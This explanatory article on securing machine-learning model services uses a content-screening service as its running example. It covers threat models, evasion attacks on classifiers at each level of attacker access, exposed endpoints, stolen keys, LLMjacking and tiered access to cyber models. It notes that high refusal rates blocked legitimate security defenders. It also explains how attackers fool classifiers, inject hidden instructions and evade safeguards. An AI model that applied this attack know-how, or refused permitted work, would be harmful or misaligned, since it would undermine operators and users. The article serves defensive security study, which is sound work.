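# Securing the systems that serve machine-learning models

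## The parts of a model service and who can attack each

A model service receives requests over a network, runs a machine-learning model on them and returns the outputs. Most users of large models reach them this way. According to *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), few organisations have the accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks), data and engineers that such models need, so a provider hosts the model and sells access to it.

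MLSysBook's *Security & Privacy*, a chapter of an online textbook, defines security as protecting data, models and infrastructure from anyone who would read, alter or disrupt them without permission. Models add a difficulty that most software does not have. Without breaking into anything, a caller with a valid account can send an input built to make the model answer wrongly. The US standards institute NIST (2025) catalogues such attacks and leaves attacks on the hosting platform to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. The two kinds of attack are hard to separate in a running service, because what an attacker can do to the model depends on what the platform reveals and how often it answers.

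### One request, from gateway to bill

The running example is an online service that screens posts. Forums and shops send it the text and images that their users upload. A classifier labels each post as permitted or forbidden, and permitted posts go on to a language model that writes a reply. Each forum or shop is a tenant, a customer that shares the servers with other customers. The company that runs the service rents those servers from a cloud firm. It built its classifier on weights (the numbers a model learns in training) downloaded from a public repository.

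A post first reaches the gateway. Authentication establishes who is calling, usually from a secret key sent with the request. Authorisation decides what that caller may do, for instance use the classifier but not the language model. The gateway also limits the number of requests and records usage. Preprocessing then decodes the image, scales it to the classifier's fixed input size, and splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The safety classifier scores the post for each forbidden category and blocks it if any score passes a threshold.

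For a permitted post, the company's application code assembles the input to the language model. *BlockJack* (2026), a study of attacks on shared servers, describes the usual arrangement, in which a chat template marks each speaker's role and fixed system instructions may come first. Both are the same for every user of a service, so the user's own text is the main thing that varies between requests.

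The inference engine, software such as vLLM or SGLang, schedules the request on an accelerator and runs it in two phases. Prefill processes the input, and decode then produces the output one token at a time. To avoid recomputing earlier text, the engine keeps intermediate results in a key-value cache. It divides this cache into blocks, each covering a fixed number of token positions, and a table for each request records which physical block holds which stretch of text. The engine consults that table for every read and write. An accelerator's memory can hold several tenants' requests at once, so a wrong table entry could point one tenant's request at another's data.

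The reply returns through the gateway, sometimes passing another classifier that screens outputs, and the gateway bills the tenant by the token. Some services also return log-probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each token was. As Zhou and colleagues note, the interface determines how much an attacker can observe. It is also the customer's only way to see what ran and what it cost.

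### What a robustness figure assumes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. In the screening service it might be a forbidden image whose pixels a spammer has nudged until the classifier lets it through. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. The budget is often a cap, ε, on the change to any single pixel or other input value. For a classifier *f* and test inputs *x* with true labels *y*:

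$$Acc(\varepsilon) = \text{share of } (x, y) \text{ with } f(x+\delta) = y, \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here δ is the alteration that the attack finds for each input. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which concerns classifiers used in cybersecurity, condenses the whole curve into a Robustness Index, the average accuracy over all budgets up to a chosen maximum:

$$RI = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} Acc(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

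The index runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. It depends on which attack produced the curve, because the same classifier scores higher against a weaker attack.

The possible strength of an attack depends on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel of an input image for the greatest effect. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, either scores or just the final label. NIST places a range of gray-box cases in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. Researchers mostly test with white-box access because, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), it permits the strongest attacks and so measures a defence most accurately.

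The attacker's assumed access can change the measured robustness a lot. One face-recognition model in *StyleAT* (2026) has 49% robust accuracy against an attacker with white-box access. The figure is 90–97% when the attacker instead prepares the altered photographs on networks of a different architecture and transfers them. A model behind a gateway may be less robust than this, because its attackers can query it, whereas a pure transfer attacker never queries the target. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) compares eleven black-box attacks on eight models. An attack that reads the model's scores did the most damage on five of the models and beat the best transfer attack on seven. Among attacks that see only labels, a different method did best. The robustness figure that a screening service's operator may quote therefore depends on whether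 the service returns a score or only a verdict.

Security researchers call such a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one there is often no experiment that could prove the defence wrong. In a service, though, somebody has to make the assumptions true. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) defines a black-box attacker as someone who has no direct access to the model, its code or its data, and holds only an access token obtained as a legitimate user. That description fits the screening service's attackers only while the weights stay on the server and the gateway checks tokens. If the operator also relies on a query budget, the number of requests an attacker can make before the service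 stops them or the money runs out, something has to enforce that too.

An ordinary product decision can make the assumption false. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) describes how reverse engineering may expose the internals of models that developers compress and ship to smartphones. If the screening company put its classifier into a phone app to save on server costs, anyone who reverse-engineered the app could take their time preparing images to fool it, and many of those images would probably also work against the online copy.

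*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which reports successful attacks on seven published defences, argues that a compelling threat model should assume the attacker at least knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. It adds that only slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make the model more robust. An operator can accept both points and still limit queries, which makes the service harder to attack without making the classifier more robust. An assessor would do well to record the security of the service and the robustness of the classifier separately.

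Research on both defences and attacks has been criticised for overlooking how models are deployed. According to *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), algorithmic defences had done little for security in practice because real deployments often violate their assumptions. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) says that attack research mostly targets stand-alone models, whereas a real input has to survive every filter and layer in front of the model. Both criticisms can apply to the same service. Rescaling an image may spoil an attacker's finely tuned alteration, while a leaked copy of the weights may undo a defence that tested well.

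Real attackers also do not need to keep their changes invisible, as acknowledged in the 2023 paper. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tests deployed image-moderation services, which are similar to the classifier in the example, against simple image transformations. These transformations require no knowledge of the model and no optimisation against it, and a robustness figure for tiny pixel changes does not measure how well a service withstands them.

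### Boundaries, attackers and goals

Zhou and colleagues divide a service into five layers: model supply, inference runtime, interface, context assembly (the code that builds the language model's input) and output. The screening classifier belongs in the interface layer because that is where they put content policies. They also draw five trust boundaries between parties that have no reason to trust one another. In the screening service, those boundaries are as follows.

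- Client and interface: posts and keys go in, and verdicts, text, any scores and response times come out. Everything an outside caller learns crosses this line.
- Tenant and tenant: two forums share an inference engine, and the requests of one can change how quickly the other gets its answer.
- Inside the language model's input: the company's instructions rank above the user's post, which ranks above third-party material such as a linked web page. Current models have no enforcement point here, since all of it arrives as tokens in one sequence.
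- Customer and provider: a forum hands over its users' posts and gets back claims about which model ran and how many tokens it used.
- Supply chain: the company depends on the people who made its downloaded weights, training data and software libraries.

Six classes of attacker cross these boundaries.

| Attacker | Access | Boundary crossed | In the screening service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-only user | Sends inputs and sees text, perhaps scores, within a query budget | Client and interface; inside the input | A spammer who adjusts an image until it passes |
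| Customisation user | Uploads training data through the service | Client and interface | A tenant who submits mislabelled posts, if the company lets tenants tune the classifier |
| Content injector | Controls pages, files or tool responses that enter the input | Inside the input | The author of a linked page with hidden instructions |
| Side-channel observer | Times the shared engine or watches encrypted traffic | Tenant and tenant; client and interface | A rival forum that infers other tenants' text from response times |
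| Provider or intermediary | Sees prompts, outputs and the serving configuration | Customer and provider | The company, or a reseller, if it runs a cheaper model than it sold |
| Supply-chain attacker | Controls training data, weights or the code that loads them | Supply chain | Someone who tampered with the downloaded weights |

The classes are not ranked by strength, and one person can belong to several. There is no row for an intruder who breaks into the servers and copies the weight files, because Zhou and colleagues exclude general cloud and hardware security from their scope. This may be the most damaging attacker for a classifier, because one successful theft turns black-box access into white-box access.

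Each security goal protects something that one of the parties could lose. Model and application confidentiality protects the weights and the system instructions. User and data confidentiality protects the posts, the replies and the training examples. Behavioural integrity requires the models to follow the provider's policy. Attackers can violate it with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a language model to break its rules) or an adversarial example that evades the classifier. Availability and cost concerns inputs that tie up the accelerators or increase a tenant's bill. Accountability and provenance requires that someone can later trace an output to the model that produced it and audit how that model behaved.

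The remaining goal is service integrity, the property that the model served, and the usage billed, are those promised. Zhou and colleagues give it a formal definition because earlier taxonomies lack it. Let *M\** be the model in the contract, *S* the function that actually answers requests, and π the published price. For every request *x* in the workload:

$$D(S(x), M^*(x)) \le \eta \quad \text{and} \quad c(S,x) = \pi(\tau_S(x))$$

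*D* measures the distance between the two output distributions, and the tolerance η allows for harmless numerical differences between machines. The second condition requires the charge *c* to equal the published price of the tokens τ that the service actually consumed. Secretly swapping in another model or compressing the contracted one beyond the tolerance breaks the first condition, and a false token count breaks the second. A customer who sees only individual outputs can't detect either violation. For the screening service, a swap would also invalidate the safety evidence, because robust accuracy measured on one classifier may not hold for a compressed copy.

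Hardware can supply part of the missing evidence. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area designed to stop the host's operator and operating system from reading or altering its memory. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) describes its purpose as protecting data in use, whereas ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit. Attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software was loaded, which a remote party can check. A TEE could keep the cloud firm from reading the classifier's weights, but it would not stop an adversarial image from fooling the classifier.

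### What 120 studies cover

Zhou and colleagues also coded 120 studies from 2020 to 2026 against this scheme: 52 attacks, 18 measurements or benchmarks, and 50 defences. Behavioural integrity appears in 53 studies (44.2%), while 16 (13.3%) cover service integrity, availability and cost, or accountability. None of the 50 defences addresses availability and cost. Only seven studies span more than one layer of the service, and none evaluates how protections at different layers work together.

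The review's sample was shaped by its search terms and preferred venues. It includes 28 studies from 2025 against 55 from 2024, a drop the review attributes to slow indexing and citation, not to a decline in research. It covers only representative studies of behavioural integrity but aimed for full coverage of the other goals, so the field's true share of behavioural work is no lower than 44.2%. The 13.3% figure could be too high, because behavioural studies were undersampled, or too low, because the review may have missed work on the rarer topics. One author coded all the studies and a second independently coded 30 of them, with agreement (Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect) between 0.71 and 0.94 depending on the question.

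The corpus covers only language models, so it leaves out most research on adversarial images, and therefore much of the work relevant to the screening classifier. For scale, NIST counted more than 11,000 references on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024.

Researchers have tested attacks on real services far more often than defences. Of the 70 attack and measurement studies, 45 (64.3%) included a production service, compared with 15 of the 50 defences (30%). One possible reason is that, by the paper's count, 30 of the 50 defences have to be installed in the provider's own runtime or model, and an outside researcher cannot do that on someone else's live system. An operator who adopts one of the 35 defences not tested on a production service has no production result from the study that proposed it.

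## How an attacker's access changes a classifier's robustness

### The evasion problem

Let *f* be a classifier, *x* an input with true label *y*, and *d* a measure of the distance between two inputs. To evade the classifier, an attacker has to find an input *x′* such that

$$d(x, x') \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne y$$

For images, *d* is usually the largest change to any pixel value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Many tests use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with ε = 4/255. This lets each value change by up to four of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

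Any wrong label solves the problem as written, which makes this an untargeted attack. A targeted attack has to produce one particular label. The spammer in the screening service has a targeted problem, because the service blocks a post if any forbidden category's score passes its threshold, so changing "violence" to "hate" would still get the post blocked. Most of the figures below come from untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers, where confusing one breed of dog with another counts as a success, so they may make evasion look easier than it would be against a screening classifier.

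The error region of *x* is the set of all inputs within ε that the classifier gets wrong:

$$E_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : d(x,x') \le \varepsilon,\ f(x') \ne y\}$$

Robust accuracy is, strictly, the share of test inputs whose error region is empty. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) note in *RobustBlack* that calculating it exactly is NP-hard (no efficient method is known) even for a single-layer network. Because the exact value usually can't be computed, researchers estimate it by running attacks. A successful attack proves that an input's error region is not empty, but a failed attack may have missed an error that a better search would find, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

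The error region depends only on the classifier, the input and ε. An attacker's access affects the search for a point inside it.

### With the weights

An attacker who holds the weights can compute the gradient of the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier becomes more wrong. One backward pass through the network gives the slope of the loss for every input value at once, and a typical ImageNet picture has about 150,000 of them. The fast gradient sign method uses all of these slopes in a single step:

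$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))$$

The fast gradient sign method changes each pixel value by the full allowance, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and brings the image back within ε of the original whenever a step goes too far. Despite its name, this attack increases the loss. The usual test at this level of access is AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that needs no tuning. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by how well they withstand it.

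Gradient attacks can take very little computation. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, counted the passes that several attacks needed on ResNet-50, a widely used image network. DeepFool took about 7 forward and 37 backward passes per image, while the Carlini–Wagner attack took 16,000 of each. In either case the attacker can do the work on their own hardware, so the service's query limit doesn't constrain them, and the gateway receives nothing until the finished image arrives.

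### With scores

Without the weights, an attacker who sees scores can still estimate the gradient. The obvious way is to change one pixel value, watch the score, and move on to the next, but that would take about 150,000 queries for a single step. Natural evolution strategies (NES) instead adds random noise to the whole image. The attacker sends *n* noisy copies, computes the loss of each from the returned scores, and averages the noise patterns with the losses as weights:

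$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x+\sigma u_i, y)\,u_i$$

Here *u* is a random pattern and σ sets its strength. The average gives more weight to patterns that raised the loss, so it points roughly in the direction that increases the loss, and the attacker steps that way as if following the true gradient. TREMBA, one of the attacks in *RobustBlack*, runs NES in a compressed space that it learns from other models. TREMBA uses 20 noisy copies per step for up to 200 steps, or about 4,000 queries per image.

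The Square attack changes a randomly placed square of the image by the maximum allowed amount, keeps the change if the score moves in the attacker's favor, and then tries another square. It needs no gradient estimate. Djilani and colleagues gave it 1,000 queries per image.

Attackers often get a classifier's scores. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) reports that computer-vision services frequently return scores for their top few labels, and gives Clarifai and api4ai as examples. The paper's experiment used a standard network in place of a remote service. The goal was to make the network label 150 pictures of cats as dogs, and the Square attack failed on 13 of them, even with up to 10,000 iterations.

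The researchers then compressed the successful images as JPEG files, as many websites do with uploads. Only 15% of the Square attack's images kept nearly all their effect, and only 2% of those from SimBA, which alters one pixel value at a time. The highest share was 19%, for an attack the researchers designed to make smoother changes.

This test applied compression only after the attacks had finished searching, so the result may not carry over to the screening service, which rescales every image before classifying it. An attacker who queries a real service sends every trial image through its preprocessing, so the returned scores already reflect its effects. Djilani and colleagues cite earlier work in which preprocessing made attacks seven times less effective, until the researchers behind that work designed attacks that accounted for the preprocessing and easily overcame it.

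### With labels alone

A bare label gives no slope. A small change to most images leaves the label as it was, and the attacker learns almost nothing from the query. The useful information lies at the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, describe the search through the distance to that boundary in a direction *v*:

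$$g(v) = \min\{r > 0 : f(x + r v) \ne y\}$$

An attacker can measure *g(v)* from labels alone by taking a step along *v* large enough to change the label, then repeatedly halving the interval in which the change must occur. If *v* is scaled so that its largest entry is 1, the attack succeeds once it finds a direction with *g(v)* ≤ ε.

Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack starts from an image that already has the wrong label, often pure noise. It takes random steps along the boundary and moves a little closer to the original image whenever the label stays wrong. On ResNet-50, its final changes were about as small as those from gradient attacks, but it used 1.2 million forward passes per image. It needed far fewer to reach a change that people would hardly notice. HopSkipJump chooses its steps less randomly. At a point on the boundary, it tests many small random changes and uses their labels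 to estimate which way the boundary faces, then steps based on that estimate.

More recent attacks need far fewer queries. Liu and colleagues' method changes every pixel value by the same amount, so the attacker only has to choose whether each one goes up or down. The attacker chooses a starting pattern of signs based on the frequencies in the image, before sending any query, and then flips the signs in patches. Liu and colleagues compared the method with HopSkipJump and with ADBA, the strongest earlier method they tested, on 200 ImageNet pictures. They attacked an undefended ResNet-50 with ε set to 0.05.

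| Queries allowed per image | HopSkipJump | ADBA | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% |

HopSkipJump hardly improves between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, which is odd because it gains information with every batch. Liu and colleagues ran the rival attacks themselves, and their settings may not have suited HopSkipJump. The gap between ADBA and the new attack at 50 queries is harder to dismiss.

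They also attacked four commercial image-labelling services: Imagga, Google Cloud Vision, Tencent and Baidu. With ε again at 0.05, the new attack changed the top label for 75–100% of images, and the median successful attack took 21–23 queries. Any change of top label counted as a success, and labelling services use many overlapping labels, so some successes may be as minor as "dog" becoming "puppy". Changing a verdict of permitted or forbidden would probably be harder. Still, a limit of a few hundred queries per image would not have stopped most of these attacks.

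In 2017 the Boundary Attack fooled two live Clarifai models, one that identified brand names and one that identified celebrities. These models were harder to attack than research models, and the noise was slightly visible in some of the altered pictures. Brendel and colleagues showed selected examples but gave no success rate.

### With only a substitute model

An attacker who cannot query the target while developing an attack, or who wants to avoid leaving a trail of failed attempts, can train or download a substitute classifier for the same task. The attacker uses full access to the substitute's weights to craft an image that fools it, then sends that image to the real service once. This transfer attack can work because classifiers trained for the same task tend to learn similar decision boundaries and so make some of the same mistakes.

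Whether a transfer attack works depends heavily on how the target was trained. Djilani and colleagues ran nine transfer attacks on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with ε at 4/255, using an ordinary network as the substitute. Against an ordinary ResNet50, eight of the attacks succeeded on 44–90% of images, while the ninth, which adds one fixed pattern to every picture, succeeded on 9%. Against a ResNet50 that had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns to label adversarial examples correctly, all nine succeeded on less than 3% of images. The paper first appeared in December 2024 and the defended network dates from 2020, so the figures are a historical comparison, not an estimate of what attackers can do now.

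Those attacks also used a poorly chosen substitute. Against Swin-L, the highest-ranked classifier in the study, most of them succeeded on about 1% of images or fewer. With an adversarially trained substitute, most succeeded on 7–9%. BASES, a hybrid attack that blends several substitutes and adjusts the blend with about 20 queries to the target, rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. Part of that gain may come from a substitute that shared Swin-L's training recipe. Against an ordinary target, though, adversarially trained substitutes did worse than ordinary ones, by 35 percentage points on average. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing how the target was trained, which companies often publish.

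The screening company also built its classifier on weights from a public repository, and the spammer can download the same file. Djilani and colleagues describe earlier research in which attacks transferred better between models related by fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Attacks developed on the public model may therefore work on the company's classifier, even if the company keeps its own weights secret.

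### One classifier at every level

*RobustBlack* lets us compare attacks on the same classifier that differ only in the attacker's access. Both classifiers in this table were adversarially trained, and Swin-L was also trained on much more varied data. Each percentage is the share of images for which the attack changed the classifier's answer, at ε = 4/255. SignFlip is a label-only attack from 2020.

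| Attacker's access | Attack | ResNet50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | AutoAttack | 43.8% | 26.0% |
| Scores, 1,000 queries | Square | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| Labels, 1,000 queries | SignFlip | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary substitute, no queries | Best of ten transfer attacks | 2.9% | 1.1% |

Robust accuracy is lower than 100% minus these figures, because it also counts as errors the pictures that the classifier got wrong before any attack. On the leaderboard, this ResNet50 has a robust accuracy of 35.0%, while subtraction would give 56%.

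For at least 43.8% of the pictures, some allowed change makes the ResNet50 misclassify them. The Square attack, which uses the model's scores but not its weights, failed to find such a change for most of these pictures with 1,000 queries. SignFlip, which uses only the predicted label, failed for about nine in ten. Hiding the weights, and then the scores as well, greatly reduced the number of errors these attacks found.

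The lower rows are less secure than they look. Against Swin-L, a transfer attack with a well-chosen substitute does about as well as the Square attack, without sending any trial queries. SignFlip is also no longer the best attack available to someone who sees only labels. Liu and colleagues report a success rate of about 50% with 1,000 queries against an adversarially trained WideResNet (a wider relative of ResNet). Their main ImageNet tests allow changes about three times as large as those in *RobustBlack*, so the two results are not directly comparable, but 4.3% is unlikely to be a good estimate for a label-only service today.

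Classifiers that did well against AutoAttack usually also did well against the black-box attacks. One exception was a classifier that blends an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one. AutoAttack did slightly worse against it than against Swin-L (25.5%), but BASES with ordinary substitutes succeeded on 4.8% of its images and 1.3% of Swin-L's. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network shares weaknesses with the ordinary substitutes. An operator who chose between the two classifiers by leaderboard score alone could miss the blended one's greater vulnerability to BASES.

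### Whether hiding the model is a defence

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key should need to stay secret, because users can replace it after a leak. By analogy, a classifier should stay robust against an attacker who knows how it was built.

A classifier's weights make a bad secret key, because replacing them after a theft means retraining the classifier, and the new classifier may repeat many of the old one's mistakes. In *RobustBlack*, the strongest transfer attack used images prepared on one ordinary network to fool another, with different weights and a different architecture, 90% of the time. Adversarial training helps, but a thief who stole an adversarially trained classifier would have an excellent substitute for its successor on which to prepare attacks.

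Keeping information about a classifier secret makes attacks more expensive, which matters to spammers. If an attack needs 1,000 queries per image, a spammer with 10,000 images needs up to ten million requests. Someone has to pay for those requests, and a service that compares requests over time has many chances to notice the attack. Withholding scores takes the operator little effort, although some tenants may want the scores to set their own thresholds.

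The operator can't rely on attacks needing many queries, because the number depends on the best search method available, and search methods have improved quickly. In 2017 the Boundary Attack used 1.2 million queries per image on a ResNet-50. In 2026 the new attack in Liu and colleagues used a median of 39 queries when it succeeded on the same architecture. Much of this difference comes from the stopping rule, since the older attack continued until it could shrink the change no further, while the newer one stopped once the change was within ε. With the same stopping rule and a limit of 100 queries, the new attack still succeeded about four times as often as HopSkipJump against the same classifier. The spammer may also need to search only once, because a successful image can be uploaded many times.

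Black-box robustness therefore lasts only as long as access control works. That includes enforcing the query budget across all of an attacker's accounts and keeping scores from leaking through another route, such as a debugging interface. If the ResNet50's weights leaked, the attack success rate would immediately rise from 4% or 16% to at least 44%. Switching from the ResNet50 to Swin-L lowers AutoAttack's success rate from 43.8% to 26.0%, and this improvement would remain after a leak because the attacker in that test already has the weights.

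A defence can make a classifier's errors harder to find, or it can reduce the number of errors. An assessor can often tell which it does by repeating a test with more access. If the defence stops an attacker who sees only labels but fails against one who has the model's weights, it was mostly making errors harder to find.

Testing a classifier with gradient attacks can overstate its robustness if the defence interferes with gradients. Defensive distillation, an early defence that trains one network on another's outputs, cut the success of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5% by making the gradients vanish. Brendel and colleagues gave the Boundary Attack only the labels of two such networks, and it still found small changes that fooled them. For the network trained on small colour photographs, the typical change was about one and a half times as large as for an undefended network. For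 the one trained on handwritten digits, it was barely larger. Anyone who holds the weights can also run the model and read its labels, so a classifier that withstands gradient attacks but falls to a label-only attack is not robust against them. An assessor should therefore run both kinds of attack even when the weights are available. Only a certificate, a mathematical proof that the error region is empty, would make the result independent of how well somebody searched.

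## Deciding who may use the model

Hiding a classifier's weights and scores makes its errors harder to find only if the service rejects unauthorized callers. The operator has to decide who may send requests, what each caller's key permits, how long the key lasts, and whether to identify its holder.

### Authenticating every endpoint

An endpoint is a network address at which a program accepts requests. The screening service's endpoints include the gateway, the inference engine behind it, and any test copy that a developer has left running. If a stranger can reach the engine directly, the gateway's limits and usage records don't apply, and a spammer could test images all day without paying. When this happens, the engine's logs contain requests that the gateway never recorded.

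Developers often leave internal endpoints open because they expect the private network to keep strangers out, but one wrong firewall rule can expose those endpoints. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) measures the problem for Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. Ollama installs with a single command and has no built-in authentication. If its port is reachable from the internet, anyone who finds it can query the model, download new models to the machine, and create, copy or delete models there.

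Internet scans suggest that many operators have left endpoints open, although the figures depend heavily on the method. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that Mysterium VPN, a company that sells privacy software, counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Only 2% of them, about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, a login that a web server requires before it answers. Scanners easily recognise servers that answer everyone but tend to miss well-protected ones, which may give no hint that they run AI. The other 98% is therefore not the share of all AI services that lack authentication, and some of those endpoints may require a key at a later step.

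Intruder, a security firm, sent the word "Hello" to over 5,000 Ollama servers that listed a model, and 31% replied without requiring a login. The others may have required one, or may have been slow or broken. Cisco had found 18% in September 2025. Intruder sees the increase as an upward trend, though the two firms may have sampled different servers.

The number of exposed systems seems to be growing. According to eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*, the scanning company Censys found more than 294,000 addresses exposing one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. An exposed address may still require a login, but Censys also notes that attackers are exploiting a flaw in LiteLLM, a popular gateway program, that lets them send commands to its database without logging in. Operators therefore have to patch the gateway as well as switch on its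 authentication. Help Net Security's *AIMap* describes an open-source scanner of the same name that operators can use to look for their own forgotten endpoints.

### Limiting what each key can do

A secret key proves only that the caller has a copy of it. The damage a thief can do depends on what the key permits, so an operator should give each key only the rights that its holder's work requires. In the screening service, for example, the key for a forum's web server should let it request verdicts on posts but not start training jobs.

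| Right | What a thief could do with it | Possible sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Query for verdicts | Search for an image that passes; run up the tenant's bill | Traffic from new addresses or at unusual hours |
| Query for scores | Run the same search with more information per query | Score requests from a tenant that never used scores |
| Upload training data | Submit mislabelled posts | Uploads from a new source, or labels that contradict earlier ones |
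| Fine-tune | Train a classifier that lets spam through | A training job nobody scheduled, then a jump in permitted posts |
| Administer | Change thresholds, issue keys, copy weights | New users or keys, or large reads of the weight files |

Permission to see a model's scores should be separate from permission to see its labels because, in Djilani and colleagues' tests, the attack that read scores succeeded more often than the label-only attack with the same number of queries. A stolen administrator's key is far more dangerous than either permission, because the thief can use it to copy the weights and gain white-box access.

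Rankiteo's *AWS and Operation Bizarre Bazaar Victims* summarises research by FortiGuard Labs into thieves who use leaked administrator keys to companies' accounts with AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The thieves create a new user, subscribe to expensive models and leave the company to pay. Some also generate separate keys for Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service. A leaked key that permitted only queries to one model would still let thieves run up a bill, but it wouldn't let them create users or subscribe to anything. A log of account changes would show the new user and the subscriptions, possibly before the bill arrived.

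### Expiring and revoking keys

Deleting the leaked key would not end such an attack, because the new user and the Bedrock keys would still work. To revoke a stolen key properly, an operator also has to find and cancel everything the thief created with it, and has missed something if requests continue afterward.

Expiry limits the damage from thefts that nobody has noticed. A theft can go unnoticed for a long time because, as Red Sky Alliance points out, a model request made with a stolen but valid identity looks just like legitimate use to the cloud service. Auth0, which sells login software, advises operators to look for unusual patterns of use instead of one obvious break-in. For a forum that normally sends a few thousand posts a day to the classifier, a night of long requests to the language model might be such a pattern.

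Criminals also use stolen access to model services, or sell it, and leave the victim with the bill. Security firms call this LLMjacking. Cohen and Fogel (2026), of Pillar Security, set up honeypots (decoy servers that record attacks) and captured 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), the operation they uncovered scanned the internet for Ollama and vLLM servers without authentication, tested the quality of their answers, and sold access at a discount. The 35,000 sessions were attacks on decoys, so they are weak evidence of how many real operators lost money.

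An operator can avoid most long-lived keys. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes an arrangement in which a customer's program first gets a signed token from the customer's own identity provider, such as its cloud platform. Anthropic checks the token against rules the customer has set, then returns an access token that expires within minutes. If a thief copies the access token from a log file, it will probably have expired before the thief can use it. Short expiry protects much less well against a thief who controls the customer's server, because the thief can keep requesting new tokens.

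### The same model with different safeguards

An operator can identify the calling account from a valid key but may learn nothing about the person behind it. That may be acceptable for a screening service, but it is harder to accept for models that can find and exploit flaws in other people's software.

Security professionals sometimes need a model to write an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, to prove that the flaw is real. Criminals ask for the same code, and a safety classifier can't always distinguish the two groups by the text of their requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates as developers tried to block criminals. With tiered access, developers try to solve this problem by offering the same model with different safeguards, depending on what they have verified about each user.

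In June 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. It was the same underlying model as the more widely available Fable 5, but with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both models followed. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

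Because both products run on one model, someone who evades the safeguards on Fable, the public version, gets much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations without passing an identity check. Tiered access therefore depends on how robust those safeguards are, as well as on the identity checks.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the programme for vetted users of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, for GPT-6 Astra. The table gives the rules as they stood at the end of November and start of December 2026.

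| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | No default cap on users |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 users |
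| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, code review | Astra keeps its standard safeguards, except for some users in organisations that also have Red |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised security assessments and vulnerability research | Astra refuses less; the specialised GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

An individual who applies to Anthropic shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. An organisation applying for Red Team Access must also provide evidence of its work. A testing firm might provide an accreditation, while an in-house team needs proof of a security programme and confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application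 for Specialized Access.

Organisations must also attest to security controls. For Red Team Access, these include background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant login, which uses credentials that a fake website can't trick users into giving away. Anthropic's console enforces some of the requirements. For Defense Access, it requires API keys to expire within seven days until 15 December 2026, and accepts no API keys after that date. For background checks and devices, Anthropic may have only the organisation's attestation to rely on.

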